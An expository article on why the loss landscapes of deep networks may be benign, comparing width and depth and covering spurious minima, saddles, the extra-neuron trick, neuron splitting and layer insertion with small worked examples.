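# Depth, Width and Benign Loss Landscapes in Deep Networks

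## The question and the terms it uses

An artificial neural network is a function with a large set of adjustable numbers, called weights. Training a network means searching for weights that make its outputs match a set of examples. Nearly all training uses some form of gradient descent, which starts from random weights and repeatedly makes the small change that lowers the error fastest. Because each step depends only on the slope of the error at the current weights, gradient descent can in principle stop at weights that no small change improves, even if much better weights exist elsewhere, yet large networks train well.

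A network's loss landscape is its error as a function of all its weights. Researchers call a landscape "benign" if it has no serious traps. They still don't know why the landscapes of large networks should be benign. Some explanations credit width, the number of neurons in each layer, and others credit depth, the number of layers.

### Networks, depth and width

A feed-forward network passes its input x through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies what it receives by a matrix of weights, adds a vector of constants (the biases, which count among the weights) and applies a fixed nonlinear function φ, the activation function, to every entry of the result. The last layer usually has no activation. In the notation of Sun, Li and colleagues (2020), in *The Global Landscape of Neural Networks*, a survey of the field, the whole function is

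f(x) = W_L φ(W_{L−1} … φ(W₂ φ(W₁x + b₁) + b₂) … + b_{L−1}).

Most of the theory concerns one activation, the rectified linear unit (ReLU), φ(z) = max(0, z), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Each entry of an activation's output is the output of one neuron, and the layers of neurons between the network's input and output are called hidden layers.

Depth, L, is the number of weight layers, so a two-layer network has one hidden layer. Width, m, is the number of neurons in a hidden layer. When layers differ in size, some papers, including Safran and Shamir's *On the Quality of the Initial Basin in Overspecified Neural Networks* (2015), define width as the size of the largest.

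### The loss and its critical points

Suppose there are n training examples, each an input xᵢ with a desired output yᵢ. Write θ for all the weights together. The training loss is the average

F(θ) = (1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(f_θ(xᵢ), yᵢ),

where ℓ measures the error on one example, often by the squared difference. A function is convex if the straight line between any two points on its graph never passes below the graph, and a convex function has no local minimum that is worse than its global one. The usual choices of ℓ are convex in the network's output. F is generally not convex in the weights, because the weights of successive layers multiply one another and pass through the activations.

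The gradient ∇F is the vector of first derivatives of F, one for each weight, and it points in the direction of steepest increase. Gradient descent therefore moves the other way:

θ_{t+1} = θ_t − η∇F(θ_t),

with a step size η, the learning rate. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the version in everyday use, estimates the gradient at each step from a small random batch of examples.

A critical point is a setting of the weights where the gradient of the loss is zero, so gradient descent stops there. It is a local minimum if no nearby setting has a lower loss, and a global minimum if no other setting does. A local minimum is spurious if its loss is higher than that of a global minimum. A saddle is a critical point from which the loss rises in some directions and falls in others.

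The Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, usually distinguishes these. Its eigenvalues give the curvature of the loss along a set of perpendicular directions. If all of them are positive at a critical point, the point is a local minimum. If at least one is negative, the loss falls in that direction and the point is a strict saddle. If some are zero, the classification can depend on higher derivatives. *Identifying and attacking the saddle point problem in high-dimensional non-convex optimization* (Dauphin, Gulcehre and colleagues, 2014) illustrates the difference with two small functions. At the origin of 5x² − y², moving 0.1 along y lowers the value by 0.01. At the origin of x³ − 3xy², every second derivative is zero, and moving 0.1 in the negative x direction lowers the value by only 0.001. This second origin is a degenerate saddle, where a way down exists but the slope nearby is so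 slight that descent is very slow.

### An example with two weights

The smallest network that shows most of this has one input, one hidden neuron, no biases and no activation: f(x) = w₂·w₁·x. Here L = 2 and m = 1. Let the target be y = x, and train on the single example x = 1, y = 1. With half the squared error as the loss,

F(w₁, w₂) = ½(w₁w₂ − 1)².

Goodfellow, Vinyals and Saxe (2014), in *Qualitatively characterizing neural network optimization problems*, used the same problem, without the factor ½, as a miniature of neural network training. The function f is linear in x, yet F is a fourth-degree polynomial in the weights. Its gradient is

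∂F/∂w₁ = (w₁w₂ − 1)w₂,  ∂F/∂w₂ = (w₁w₂ − 1)w₁.

Both derivatives are zero only at the origin, where the loss is ½, and on the two branches of the hyperbola w₁w₂ = 1, where the loss is zero. Every point on the hyperbola is a global minimum and gives the same function, y = x.

The Hessian has w₂² and w₁² on its diagonal and 2w₁w₂ − 1 in the two other places. At the origin it becomes

[ 0  −1 ]
[ −1  0 ]

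with eigenvalues −1 and +1. The eigenvalue −1 belongs to the direction (1, 1). Along it w₁ = w₂ = t, and the loss is ½(t² − 1)², which falls from ½ to 0 as t goes from 0 to 1. The eigenvalue +1 belongs to (1, −1), along which the loss is ½(t² + 1)² and rises. So the origin is a strict saddle, and the landscape has no spurious local minimum. (With three or more weights in the chain, the Hessian at the origin is zero and the saddle is degenerate.)

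The landscape is still not convex. The points (2, ½) and (½, 2) are both global minima on the same branch of the hyperbola, but the loss at their midpoint, (1.25, 1.25), is 0.158. The zero-loss path between them curves along the hyperbola.

Gradient descent from w₁ = 0.1, w₂ = 0.3 with learning rate 0.5 runs as follows.

| Step | w₁ | w₂ | w₁w₂ | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.100 | 0.300 | 0.030 | 0.470 |
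| 1 | 0.246 | 0.349 | 0.086 | 0.418 |
| 2 | 0.405 | 0.461 | 0.187 | 0.331 |
| 3 | 0.592 | 0.625 | 0.370 | 0.198 |
| 4 | 0.789 | 0.812 | 0.641 | 0.065 |
| 5 | 0.935 | 0.954 | 0.892 | 0.006 |
| 6 | 0.987 | 1.004 | 0.991 | 0.00004 |

At the first step, the product w₁w₂ is 0.03, so the gradient is (−0.97 × 0.3, −0.97 × 0.1). Subtracting half the gradient adds 0.1455 to w₁ and 0.0485 to w₂. Progress is slow at first because the starting point lies near the saddle, where the gradient is small. Close to the origin, each step multiplies the sum w₁ + w₂ by about 1.5 and the difference w₂ − w₁ by about 0.5, so the weights move away from the saddle in the downhill direction while the gap between them shrinks. From a starting point a hundred times nearer to the origin, at (0.001, 0.003), descent takes only eleven or twelve more steps. But weights that start near the origin on the line w₂ = −w₁ move into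 the saddle and stay there, although the slightest disturbance off the line is enough for them to escape.

In this example, as in larger networks, two settings of the weights that compute the same function can behave differently under gradient descent. At a solution (a, 1/a), the Hessian has eigenvalue 0 along the hyperbola and a² + 1/a² across it. The curvature across the hyperbola is 2 at (1, 1) and about 16 at (4, ¼), where gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.5 would move the weights out of the valley.

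### The puzzle

A larger network need not have so simple a landscape. In *Exponentially many local minima for single neurons*, Auer, Herbster and Warmuth studied one neuron with d inputs, a logistic (S-shaped) activation and squared error. They constructed sets of n examples for which the loss has at least ⌊n/d⌋ᵈ local minima, which is 25 for ten examples with two inputs and ten billion for a hundred examples with ten inputs. The construction relies on examples that no setting of the weights fits exactly. They found that the bad minima disappear when some setting fits every example, an early sign that the data matter as much as the architecture. Bad minima also occur outside such constructions. In experiments described in *Spurious Local Minima are Common in Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks* (2017), ordinary gradient descent often stopped in spurious minima of small ReLU networks, and more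 often as the networks grew.

In everyday practice, though, large networks reach very low training error. Goodfellow and colleagues looked for the obstacles directly by measuring the loss along the straight line from a network's initial weights θ₀ to its trained weights θ₁, at points (1 − α)θ₀ + αθ₁ for α between 0 and 1. They tested seven models of the time, including fully connected networks on MNIST (a set of handwritten digits), a convolutional network for small colour images and a recurrent network for text. In most of them the loss fell smoothly in a nearly convex curve. The loss in the two-weight example also falls steadily on the line from (0.1, 0.3) to (1, 1), from 0.470 through 0.206 at the midpoint to zero.

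There were exceptions. The convolutional network had a low barrier close to its starting point, and a generative model had a poor local minimum on the line, though SGD had not come near it. The team concluded that SGD succeeds because "these tasks are relatively easy to optimize". They also noted that they had chosen only networks known to perform well.

Later work weakened the case for inferring an easy landscape from the loss along a straight line. Frankle (2020), in *Revisiting "Qualitatively Characterizing Neural Network Optimization Problems"*, repeated the test on networks that were standard by then, measuring loss on test examples because using the full training set took too much computation. The MNIST result held. For two networks trained on the small colour images of CIFAR-10, the loss stayed near its initial value along most of the line, and for the 50-layer ResNet-50 on the much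 larger ImageNet, it stayed there until the very end. The line crossed a barrier when Frankle started it slightly later in training, from about step 16 of 62,560 on CIFAR-10 and about step 256 of 112,590 on ImageNet.

Lucas, Bae and colleagues (2021), in *Analyzing Monotonic Linear Interpolation in Neural Network Loss Landscapes*, then showed how to break the pattern. Large learning rates, batch normalisation (which rescales neuron outputs within each batch) and Adam (an optimiser that adapts the step for each weight) all made the loss more likely to rise along the line. Image networks trained with Adam showed a rise 3.2 times as often as those trained with SGD, yet they still trained without difficulty. Steady descent along the line remains common in some settings. *Visualizing the loss landscapes of physics-informed neural networks* (2026) reports it in all 60 trials on networks that solve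 differential equations. But a rise along the line does not make training hard, and steady descent reveals little about the rest of the landscape, since the line can be drawn only after training is finished.

Existing theory only partly explains why training succeeds. Lavie, Levi and Kahn (2026) note in *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* that there are proofs of successful training for certain very large networks, but that training often goes well even when the conditions of those proofs don't hold.

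### Extra neurons or extra layers

Safran and Shamir suggest that width helps because a larger network gives descent more directions in which the loss might fall, so it is less likely to get stuck, even though the larger search space seems to make the problem harder. Practical experience supports this. Sun and colleagues cite the observation that wide networks reach lower error than narrow ones, and the finding that one can delete many weights from a trained network with little loss of performance, which suggests that the extra weights were there mainly to help the search. On this view, extra neurons remove places where descent could get stuck, and the natural way to judge whether a network is wide enough is to compare m with the number of examples n.

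The argument for depth is that the layered structure itself makes the loss landscape easier to optimize. Becker, Zhang and Lee (2018), in *Geometry of energy landscapes and the optimizability of deep neural networks*, reasoned that because shallow networks can match deep ones when trained on a deep network's outputs, the advantage of depth must lie in how easily training finds good weights rather than in what the network can express. They modeled the network as a spin glass, a model from the physics of disordered magnets, and calculated that, at a fixed number of weights, adding layers beyond the first few reduces the number of critical points and brings the minima closer together. Huang and Deng (2026), in *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics*, caution that the assumptions behind the spin-glass model remain unverified for practical architectures.

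Large networks are usually over-parameterised, meaning that they have more weights than they need to fit the training data, and one well-known argument depends only on the number of weights. Dauphin and colleagues drew on results about random functions of N variables, for which the ratio of saddles to local minima grows exponentially with N. This argument cannot separate width from depth, because a new neuron and a new layer both increase N. Networks with the same number of weights can also have different shapes. A network with ten inputs, one output and two hidden layers of 22 neurons has 10·22 + 22·22 + 22 = 726 weights, leaving out biases. A network with the same inputs and output but six hidden layers of 11 neurons also has 10·11 + 5·11·11 + 11 = 726.

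Any comparison of depth and width depends on what stays fixed. Becker and colleagues fix the number of weights, so each added layer makes all the layers narrower. Arguments for width usually fix the depth and let the width m grow, which increases the number of weights. Adding layers at constant width changes both the number of weights and the set of functions that the network can represent. Depth could therefore help in one of these setups but not in another.

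The answer depends just as much on the meaning of "benign", which may refer to the absence of spurious minima, the existence of a downhill route, or the time that descent takes. A landscape can be benign in one of these senses but not another. *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (Furman, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2026) describes models whose landscapes lack bad minima in a qualified sense, but gradient descent cannot reach, in any practical number of steps, some targets that the models can represent exactly.

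## What "benign" can mean

Papers on benign landscapes prove at least six different properties, some much weaker than others. Chen, Jiang and Wang (2025), in *A Complete Loss Landscape Analysis of Regularized Deep Matrix Factorization*, call a landscape benign if every local minimum is global and every saddle is strict, and partially benign if only one of the two holds. Kamber and Parhi (2026), in *On the Loss Landscape Geometry of Regularized Deep Matrix Factorization*, adopt both terms. By these definitions, the two-weight network f(x) = w₂w₁x has a benign landscape, while a chain of three weights has a partially benign one because its saddle at the origin is degenerate. Furman and colleagues use "benign" more loosely, to include landscapes where every point above the global minimum has a path to lower loss along which the loss never rises.

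The table gives the exact conditions. F is the loss, and each definition assumes that F has a global minimum.

| Property | Condition |
|---|---|
| No spurious minima | Every local minimum is global. |
| No spurious minima, strict saddles | In addition, the Hessian has a negative eigenvalue at every saddle. |
| No bad basins | Every basin contains a global minimum. |
| No bad valleys | For every loss level c, each connected piece of the set {θ : F(θ) ≤ c} contains a global minimum. |
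| No spurious minima under a condition | Every local minimum is global if it also has minimum norm, or if the loss includes a penalty on large weights. |
| Fast training | From random initial weights, gradient descent very probably comes within ε of the minimum loss, in a number of steps that grows at most polynomially with the size of the problem and 1/ε. |

Li, Ding and Sun (2020), in *On the Benefit of Width for Neural Networks*, define a basin as a closed, bounded set X of weights surrounded by higher loss. Precisely, for some distance ε, every point outside X has a higher loss than any point of X within ε of it. They illustrate this with two graphs that share a plateau between −3 and −1. In one graph the loss falls beyond the edge of the plateau, and in the other it first rises on both sides. Both plateaus consist of spurious local minima, but only the second lies in a bad basin.

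The set {θ : F(θ) ≤ c} is a sublevel set. If all sublevel sets are connected, there are no bad valleys, but a loss without bad valleys can still have disconnected sublevel sets. In the two-weight example, the sublevel set for any c below ½ has two pieces, one around each branch of the hyperbola w₁w₂ = 1. Both pieces contain global minima, so neither is a bad valley.

### Which property implies which

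A landscape without spurious minima has no bad basins. The lowest point of a basin is always a local minimum, because nearby points inside the basin are at least as high and those outside are higher. If every local minimum is global, each basin contains a global minimum.

A landscape without bad valleys also has no bad basins. Let c be the lowest loss in a basin. The loss just outside the basin is above c everywhere, so the connected component of {F ≤ c} containing the lowest point stays inside the basin. A basin with no global minimum would therefore contain a bad valley.

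Neither implication runs backwards. To see why the first does not, add a ReLU to the hidden neuron of the two-weight network and keep the single training example x = 1, y = 1:

F(w₁, w₂) = ½(w₂·max(0, w₁) − 1)².

Wherever w₁ is negative, the neuron outputs zero and the loss is ½. Small changes to the weights don't change the loss, so every point in that half-plane is a spurious local minimum. Yet there is no bad basin or bad valley, because from any of these points one can set w₂ to 1 and raise w₁ to 0 without changing the loss, then raise w₁ to 1 while the loss falls to zero.

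Gradient descent does not take this route, because the gradient is zero in the half-plane. If the two weights start as independent Gaussians with the same spread, and the steps are small, five in eight starts fail. Half begin with w₁ < 0. Another eighth begin with w₁ > 0 and w₂ < −w₁, and descent pushes w₁ below zero before w₂ turns positive. Sun and colleagues conjecture that in wide networks without bad basins, spurious minima attract only a tiny share of starting points once descent is noisy, but they have not proved it.

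Researchers have mistaken the absence of bad basins for the absence of spurious minima. A classical theorem, later shown to be false, held that a network with one hidden layer of at least n sigmoid neurons has no spurious minima. Its proof showed that, after an arbitrarily small nudge from any point, a strictly falling path leads to a global minimum. Sun and colleagues give a single-neuron example in which such paths exist but a spurious minimum remains. The loss is (1 − vφ(w))², with the activation φ(z) = −(z − 1)²/8. At v = 1, w = 1 the output is 0 and the loss is 1. Any small change to w makes the output negative, which raises the loss, so the point is a spurious minimum. But after a nudge to w = 1.1, lowering v steadily to −800 brings the loss down to zero.

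Bad valleys can also exist where there are no spurious minima. Consider the function of one weight

f(t) = t²(1 + t²)/(1 + t⁴).

The function f is zero at t = 0, rises to about 1.21 at t = ±1.55, and then falls towards 1 as t → ±∞. Its only critical points are the global minimum and the two maxima, which have negative curvature. The landscape therefore meets the strict definition of benign, but gradient descent from t = 2 moves outwards forever while the loss decreases towards 1. The points beyond t ≈ 2.96 form an unbounded component of {f ≤ 1.1} that contains no global minimum, which makes it a bad valley but not a basin.

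This example also shows the difference between two versions of "no bad valleys". Furman and colleagues require that every non-optimal point have a path that never raises the loss and ends at a point of strictly lower loss. The function f has this property even in its tails, because moving further out always lowers the loss a little. The condition in the table is stronger, since the path must be able to reach a global minimum.

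Even when a loss meets the stronger condition, it can decrease along a path to infinity without approaching its global minimum. Liang, Sun and Srikant (2019), in *Revisiting Landscape Analysis in Deep Neural Networks*, give the example (xyz − 1)², the loss of a linear chain of three weights, which has no spurious minima or bad valleys. At the points (x, y, z) = (−1/k, √k, 1/k), the product xyz is −k^(−3/2), so the loss falls from 4 at k = 1 towards 1 as k grows, while the second weight grows without limit. They concede that gradient descent from a sensible starting point may never follow such a path.

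### Saddles, penalties and speed

Gradient methods with random starting weights almost never converge to a strict saddle. So if a smooth landscape has no spurious minima and all its saddles are strict, a run that converges will almost always converge to a global minimum.

Degenerate saddles weaken this guarantee and also slow descent. Near the strict saddle of the two-weight example, the speed of descent is proportional to the distance from the saddle. In a chain of three equal weights, the speed is proportional to the square of the distance, so escaping from a starting point a hundred times nearer the saddle takes about a hundred times as long.

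Some results cover only part of the weight space, such as the minimum-norm points. A setting of the weights has minimum norm if no other setting that computes the same function has a smaller sum of squared weights. Among the solutions (a, 1/a) of the two-weight example, only (1, 1) and (−1, −1) have minimum norm. Furman and colleagues study tree tensor networks, the hard-to-train models mentioned earlier, which combine small arrays of weights along a tree. They prove that every minimum-norm local minimum of such a network is global for any realisable target. They argue that the condition is natural because gradient descent with infinitesimal steps stays among the minimum-norm points if it starts at one.

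Another way to restrict the solutions is to penalize the squared weights, as practitioners often do. This can remove spurious minima. Adding λ(w₁² + w₂²) to the loss of the ReLU neuron, with λ below ½, makes the flat half-plane slope down towards the origin. The origin is not a local minimum, because the loss falls along w₁ = w₂ > 0, so the only local minimum left is the global one. Yet descent from any start with w₁ < 0 still fails. Both weights shrink towards zero, but w₁ never becomes positive and the loss never drops below ½. This can happen because the ReLU has a kink, and the guarantee about strict saddles applies only to smooth functions.

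A penalty can also create spurious minima. For the loss (w₁w₂w₃ − 1)² + λ(w₁² + w₂² + w₃²), the first term has zero curvature at the origin and the penalty has positive curvature, so the origin is a local minimum with loss 1. The loss at (1, 1, 1) is 3λ, so this minimum is spurious whenever λ is below ⅓. With two weights, the first term has a direction of negative curvature at the origin, which a small penalty cannot cancel. Chen and colleagues prove that in deep linear networks with two weight layers, every critical point of the penalised loss is a global minimum or a strict saddle. With three or more layers, spurious minima can appear, although the saddles are strict for all but exceptional penalty strengths.

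Fast training differs from the other properties because it depends on the algorithm and its starting point as well as the shape of the loss. Gradient descent can train fast on a landscape with spurious minima if few starting points lead to them. Sun and colleagues therefore distinguish between proving that gradient descent escapes bad points from almost every start and proving that it avoids them from most starts. They consider the second approach more promising for neural networks.

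### One extra neuron

The weakness of "no spurious minima" as a goal became clear when researchers found that they could give the property to nearly any network. Liang, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Adding One Neuron Can Eliminate All Bad Local Minima*, studied classification into two classes, with labels y = ±1. To a network f_θ of any depth, width and activation they added one exponential neuron that connects the input directly to the output,

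f̃(x) = f_θ(x) + a·exp(wᵀx + b),

and they added a penalty λa²/2 to the loss. Their theorem assumes that the loss on each example is a smooth, non-decreasing function ℓ(−y f̃(x)) whose critical points are all global minima. It also assumes that some θ classifies all the training examples correctly, though a convex ℓ makes this second assumption unnecessary. Under these conditions, every local minimum of the new loss has a = 0, so the extra neuron contributes nothing, and θ is a global minimum of the original loss.

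The proof has three steps.

1. At a local minimum, the derivatives with respect to a and b are zero. They have the form S + λa and aS, where S is the same sum over the training examples. Multiplying the first by a and subtracting the second leaves λa² = 0, so a = 0.
2. When a = 0, changing w and b has no effect on the loss. The neuron can therefore turn slightly in any direction for free, and if a small non-zero a then lowered the loss, the point would not be a local minimum. It follows that the numbers yᵢℓ′ᵢ·exp(wᵀxᵢ + b), where ℓ′ᵢ is the slope of the loss on example i, sum to zero when multiplied by any polynomial in xᵢ.
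3. Some polynomial P classifies every training example correctly, with yᵢP(xᵢ) ≥ 1. With this choice no term of the sum is negative, so every ℓ′ᵢ must be zero, and each example has the lowest possible loss.

*Elimination of All Bad Local Minima in Deep Learning* (Kawaguchi and Kaelbling, 2019) extended the result to networks with several outputs, adding one neuron for each, and to any loss that is differentiable and convex in the output, including squared error.

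Sohl-Dickstein and Kawaguchi (2019), in *Eliminating All Bad Local Minima from Loss Landscapes*, then showed that the trick needs neither a neuron nor a network. For any loss L(θ) with minimum zero, they defined

L̃(θ, a, b) = L(θ)·(1 + (a·eᵇ − 1)²) + λa².

Setting the derivatives with respect to a and b to zero again forces a = 0. The derivative with respect to a is then −2L(θ)eᵇ, which is zero only if L(θ) = 0. Every critical point of L̃ therefore gives a global minimum of L. They left readers to judge whether this is "trivial, deep, or both".

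The spurious minima of L have moved to infinity, turning each bad basin of L into a bad valley of L̃. Suppose θ is at a spurious minimum with L = 1, and let λ = 1. With a = e⁻ᵇ, the new loss is 1 + e⁻²ᵇ, which is 2 at b = 0, 1.135 at b = 1 and 1.018 at b = 2, and approaches 1 without reaching it. The gradient of L̃ with respect to θ is the gradient of L times a positive number, so with small enough steps θ follows the same curve as on the original loss, only faster. If descent on L ends in a spurious minimum, descent on L̃ takes θ to the same minimum while b grows without bound. The barriers also remain. Since L̃ is never below L, any path that keeps L̃ under some level keeps L under it too.

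The exponential neuron is less inert, because its output changes the gradient for the other weights. Kawaguchi and Kaelbling note that this can open new downhill directions and help training. But they prove that if θ is not a global minimum of the original loss, then no finite values of the added weights give a local minimum at that θ. Descent must either bring θ to a global minimum or send the added weights to infinity. In one of their examples, the original network outputs 2 where the target is 1. The neuron can cancel the error with a = −e⁻ᵇ and w = 0, and the total loss λe⁻²ᵇ goes to zero as b grows, while the original network still outputs 2. Kawaguchi and Kaelbling suggest monitoring the size of the added weights to detect this failure.

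Ruling out both spurious minima and routes to infinity is harder. Liang and colleagues did so for networks with one hidden layer of at least n + 1 neurons, the activation max(0, z)² and a cubic penalty on every weight. For almost all sufficiently small penalty strengths, the loss goes to infinity whenever the weights do, and the network classifies all training examples correctly at every local minimum. The result depends on this unusual activation and penalty, and Liang and colleagues think such careful design may be unavoidable.

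How much "no spurious minima" is worth by itself follows from a way of splitting the error that Sun and colleagues use. Let F* be the minimum loss, θ̂ the weights at the end of training, and θ^∞ the weights that training would approach if it ran forever. Then

F(θ̂) − F* = [F(θ̂) − F(θ^∞)] + [F(θ^∞) − F*].

If θ^∞ exists and is a local minimum, the property makes the second bracket zero. It does not bound the first bracket or ensure that θ^∞ exists. It also cannot explain why large networks train better than small ones, since adding one neuron gives the property both to networks that train well and to networks that train badly.

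### Training loss and population loss

All the definitions above apply to the training loss F and equally to the population loss, which is the expected loss over the whole distribution that the examples come from,

F_pop(θ) = E[ℓ(f_θ(x), y)],

The population loss is the network's expected loss on new examples. Theorists often study it because it has an exact formula for simple distributions. *Sharp description of local minima in the loss landscape* (2026), for example, studies the population loss of two-layer ReLU networks in the teacher–student setting with Gaussian inputs. It reports families of local minima at distinct loss levels when the student is as wide as the teacher. The result on tree tensor networks also concerns a population loss, but the one-neuron theorems and the theorems that require at least as many neurons as training examples (m ≥ n) concern the training loss. The condition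 m ≥ n has no equivalent for the population loss of a continuous distribution, which in effect has infinitely many examples.

For smooth losses, there is a standard way to get from one to the other. With enough examples, the gradients and Hessians of the training loss come close to those of the population loss everywhere that matters, so a benign population landscape carries over. Wang, Díaz and Jiang (2026), in *Benign population landscapes do not transfer to empirical risk minimization*, show that this can fail if the loss has kinks. Their simplest example is

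H(t) = −t² + c|t|,

where c is the average of n independent standard Gaussian numbers. The expected value of c is zero, so the population loss is −t², which has a maximum at t = 0. But c is positive with probability ½ for every n, and then |t| outweighs t² close to zero, which creates a spurious minimum there. More examples make this minimum smaller but no rarer. The dip extends only to |t| = c/2 and has depth c²/4, so with 10,000 examples and a typical c of 0.01 it is 0.000025 deep.

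Their main theorem concerns a less artificial problem, recovering a vector x* in d dimensions from the squares of n random projections of it, using absolute error. The population landscape is benign. But for any fixed d of at least 4, the probability that the sample loss has a spurious minimum stays above 0.136 as n grows, and the expected number of such minima grows at least as fast as n^(d/2 − 1). They also cite a proof that slightly smoothing the loss makes its sample landscape benign. The theorem does not cover neural networks, but ReLU networks also have kinks, so a benign population landscape is weak evidence about a ReLU network's training loss.

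### Global minima that fit nothing

Every property in the table compares a network's weights with the best weights for that same network and data, but even the best weights may perform poorly. Suppose the inputs are the four points (±1, ±1) and the target is the product of the two coordinates. The best linear function outputs 0 for all four inputs, with a squared error of 1 on each. A deep linear network trained on these examples has no spurious minima, but its global minima are useless. Kawaguchi and Kaelbling give an example that no architecture can fit, in which two identical inputs have targets 1 and −1. Outputting 0 again minimizes the squared error.

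Many landscape theorems therefore assume a realisable target, or enough neurons to fit any n distinct examples. Either assumption makes the loss zero at a global minimum, which is necessary for "every local minimum is global" to mean that a network at a local minimum has fitted its data.

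## What adding a neuron or a layer does to an existing local minimum

One way to compare width and depth is to take a small network that has stopped at a bad local minimum, enlarge it without changing its output, and check whether the loss can now fall. It is fairly clear what enlarging means for width, because a network with an extra neuron can compute everything it could before, but for depth the meaning depends on what stays fixed.

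### Three ways to add layers

The table shows three ways to add two layers to a network with four inputs, one hidden layer of 15 ReLU neurons, one output and no biases.

| What stays fixed | Hidden layers | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| (original network) | 15 | 4·15 + 15 = 75 |
| Width | 15, 15, 15 | 4·15 + 2·15·15 + 15 = 525 |
| Number of weights | 5, 5, 5 | 4·5 + 2·5·5 + 5 = 75 |
| Function class | 15, then two layers of 15 with no activation | 4·15 + 2·15·15 + 15 = 525 |

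Adding a ReLU layer at fixed width enlarges the set of functions the network can compute. ReLU outputs are never negative, so the extra layer can pass them on unchanged, and the deeper network can still compute everything the original could. If the number of weights is fixed instead, each network can compute some functions that the other can't, so a difference in training may come from the functions as much as from the depth. Adding layers without an activation leaves the set of functions unchanged, because a product of matrices is itself a single matrix. The network in the last row therefore has 525 weights but computes exactly the same functions as the original with 75.

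Adding layers without an activation cannot remove a bad local minimum. Suppose two such layers are added before the output, so that a product of three matrices replaces the old output weights. The loss depends on these matrices only through their product, and small changes to them change the product only slightly. If the original network is at a local minimum, any three matrices whose product equals the old output weights also give a local minimum. The added layers can still change the speed of descent and create new critical points.

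### Splitting a neuron

The standard way to widen a network without changing its output is to split a neuron:

1. Pick a hidden neuron with incoming weights w and outgoing weight v.
2. Replace it with two neurons that both have incoming weights w.
3. Give them outgoing weights λv and (1 − λ)v, where λ is any real number.

Together the copies contribute λvφ(w·x) + (1 − λ)vφ(w·x) = vφ(w·x), so the network's output stays the same for every input. With more than two copies, the coefficients λ₁, λ₂, … must sum to 1, but some may be negative.

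Fukumizu and Amari (1999), in *Local Minima and Plateaus in Hierarchical Structures of Multilayer Perceptrons*, proved that splitting a neuron at a critical point always gives another critical point. Splitting replaces the neuron with two copies that keep its incoming weights w and have λ and 1 − λ times its outgoing weight, so the network's output doesn't change. Let rᵢ be the derivative of the loss on example i with respect to the output, which for half the squared error is the output minus the target. The derivative of the total loss with respect to the outgoing weight is Σᵢ rᵢφ(w·xᵢ), which is the same for both copies as for the original neuron, and therefore zero. The derivative with respect to the incoming weights is the outgoing weight times Σᵢ rᵢφ′(w·xᵢ)xᵢ. For the copies this is λ and 1 − λ times the old value, so it is also zero.

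One critical point of the small network becomes a line of critical points in the larger one, all with the same loss. Zhang and colleagues (2021) proved in *Embedding Principle of Loss Landscape of Deep Neural Networks* that the landscape of a deep network contains, in this sense, all the critical points of every narrower network, for any training data and any differentiable loss and activation.

Whether a point on the line is a minimum or a saddle depends on what happens when the copies move apart. Shift the incoming weights of one copy by (1 − λ)δ and those of the other by −λδ. The weighted average of the shifts is zero, so their first-order effects cancel. What remains is a change in the loss of about

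½ λ(1 − λ) δᵀHδ, where H = v Σᵢ rᵢφ″(w·xᵢ)xᵢxᵢᵀ.

If H is positive definite, meaning that δᵀHδ is positive for every non-zero δ, the loss rises for λ between 0 and 1 and falls for λ outside that range. If H is negative definite, the reverse holds. If H has eigenvalues of both signs, some δ lowers the loss for nearly every λ. For networks with one hidden layer and one output, Fukumizu and Amari proved that the line divides into minima and saddles in this way when the small network's minimum has a positive definite Hessian. They presented this as the first formal proof that such networks have spurious local minima.

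Fukumizu and Amari's simplest example has one input and one logistic neuron. The targets are 2φ(x) − φ(4x) plus a little noise, which two neurons can fit almost exactly. The best single neuron has input weight w = 0.475 and outgoing weight v = 0.984, and H = 1.910. If two copies of this neuron share v equally (λ = 1/2), moving their input weights a distance δ apart raises the loss by about 0.24δ². Fukumizu and Amari tried a million random points near this equal split and found a higher loss at all of them. At λ = 2, the outgoing weights are 1.968 and −0.984. The network still computes the same function, but moving the copies apart lowers the loss by about 1.91δ².

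Ding, Li and Sun (2026), in *A Geometric Characterization of the Stationary Plateau for Two-Layer Neural Networks*, extended the classification to any number of copies. They call H the "inner Hessian". They assume one hidden layer, one output, squared error, an activation with a continuous second derivative, and a starting minimum with non-zero loss. Their main results are:

- If H is positive definite, a split point is a local minimum when every λⱼ is positive, and otherwise a saddle.
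- If H is negative definite, it is a local minimum when exactly one λⱼ is positive and all the others are negative, and otherwise a saddle.
- If H has eigenvalues of both signs, every split point is a saddle.
- If H is merely non-zero, every split point whose coefficients fit neither of the two sign patterns is a saddle.

Splitting a neuron at a saddle gives only saddles.

An example with three copies and one input shows why mixed signs guarantee a saddle. Let the coefficients be 1, ½ and −½, and let h be the single entry of H. If the copies move by distances uⱼ with Σⱼλⱼuⱼ = 0, the loss changes by about ½hΣⱼλⱼuⱼ². Moving the copies with coefficients 1 and ½ by u and −2u changes it by 1.5hu². Moving the copies with coefficients 1 and −½ by u and 2u changes it by −0.5hu². One of these moves lowers the loss whether h is positive or negative. With two copies, the coefficients always fit one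 of the two sign patterns except at λ = 0 and λ = 1, so it takes at least three copies to get a whole region that is certain to consist of saddles.

Splitting does not always create a saddle. Ding and colleagues show that if small changes to a neuron's incoming weights do not affect its output on the training data, every split point is a local minimum. Their theorems do not cover ReLU because of its kink, but it behaves similarly. Away from the kink, the copies of a ReLU neuron together act like one neuron whose incoming weights are a weighted average of theirs. Splitting a ReLU neuron at a local minimum therefore gives only local minima, provided that v is not zero and no training example is exactly at the kink.

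Saddles are more common in networks with several outputs, where v is a vector. The copies can then share each component of v in a different proportion. This leaves the output and the loss unchanged, but in general it makes the gradient non-zero, because the outputs' contributions to the gradient previously cancelled without each being zero. Such points lie arbitrarily close to the split point, so some nearby points have lower loss. Fukumizu and Amari concluded that every point on their critical line is a saddle in this case, and left open whether networks with several outputs have spurious minima of another kind.

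### Inserting a layer

Bai, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Embedding Principle in Depth for the Loss Landscape Analysis*, proved a counterpart for depth. Their operation, which they call lifting, inserts a layer into a fully connected network under three conditions:

1. The new layer is at least as wide as the narrower of the two layers it joins.
2. On every training input, each new neuron operates on a straight, sloping piece of its activation function.
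3. The weights on either side of the new layer multiply out to the weights they replace, with the biases adjusted to match. All other weights stay the same.

If the original network was at a critical point, so is the deeper one, and the two have the same output on the training data.

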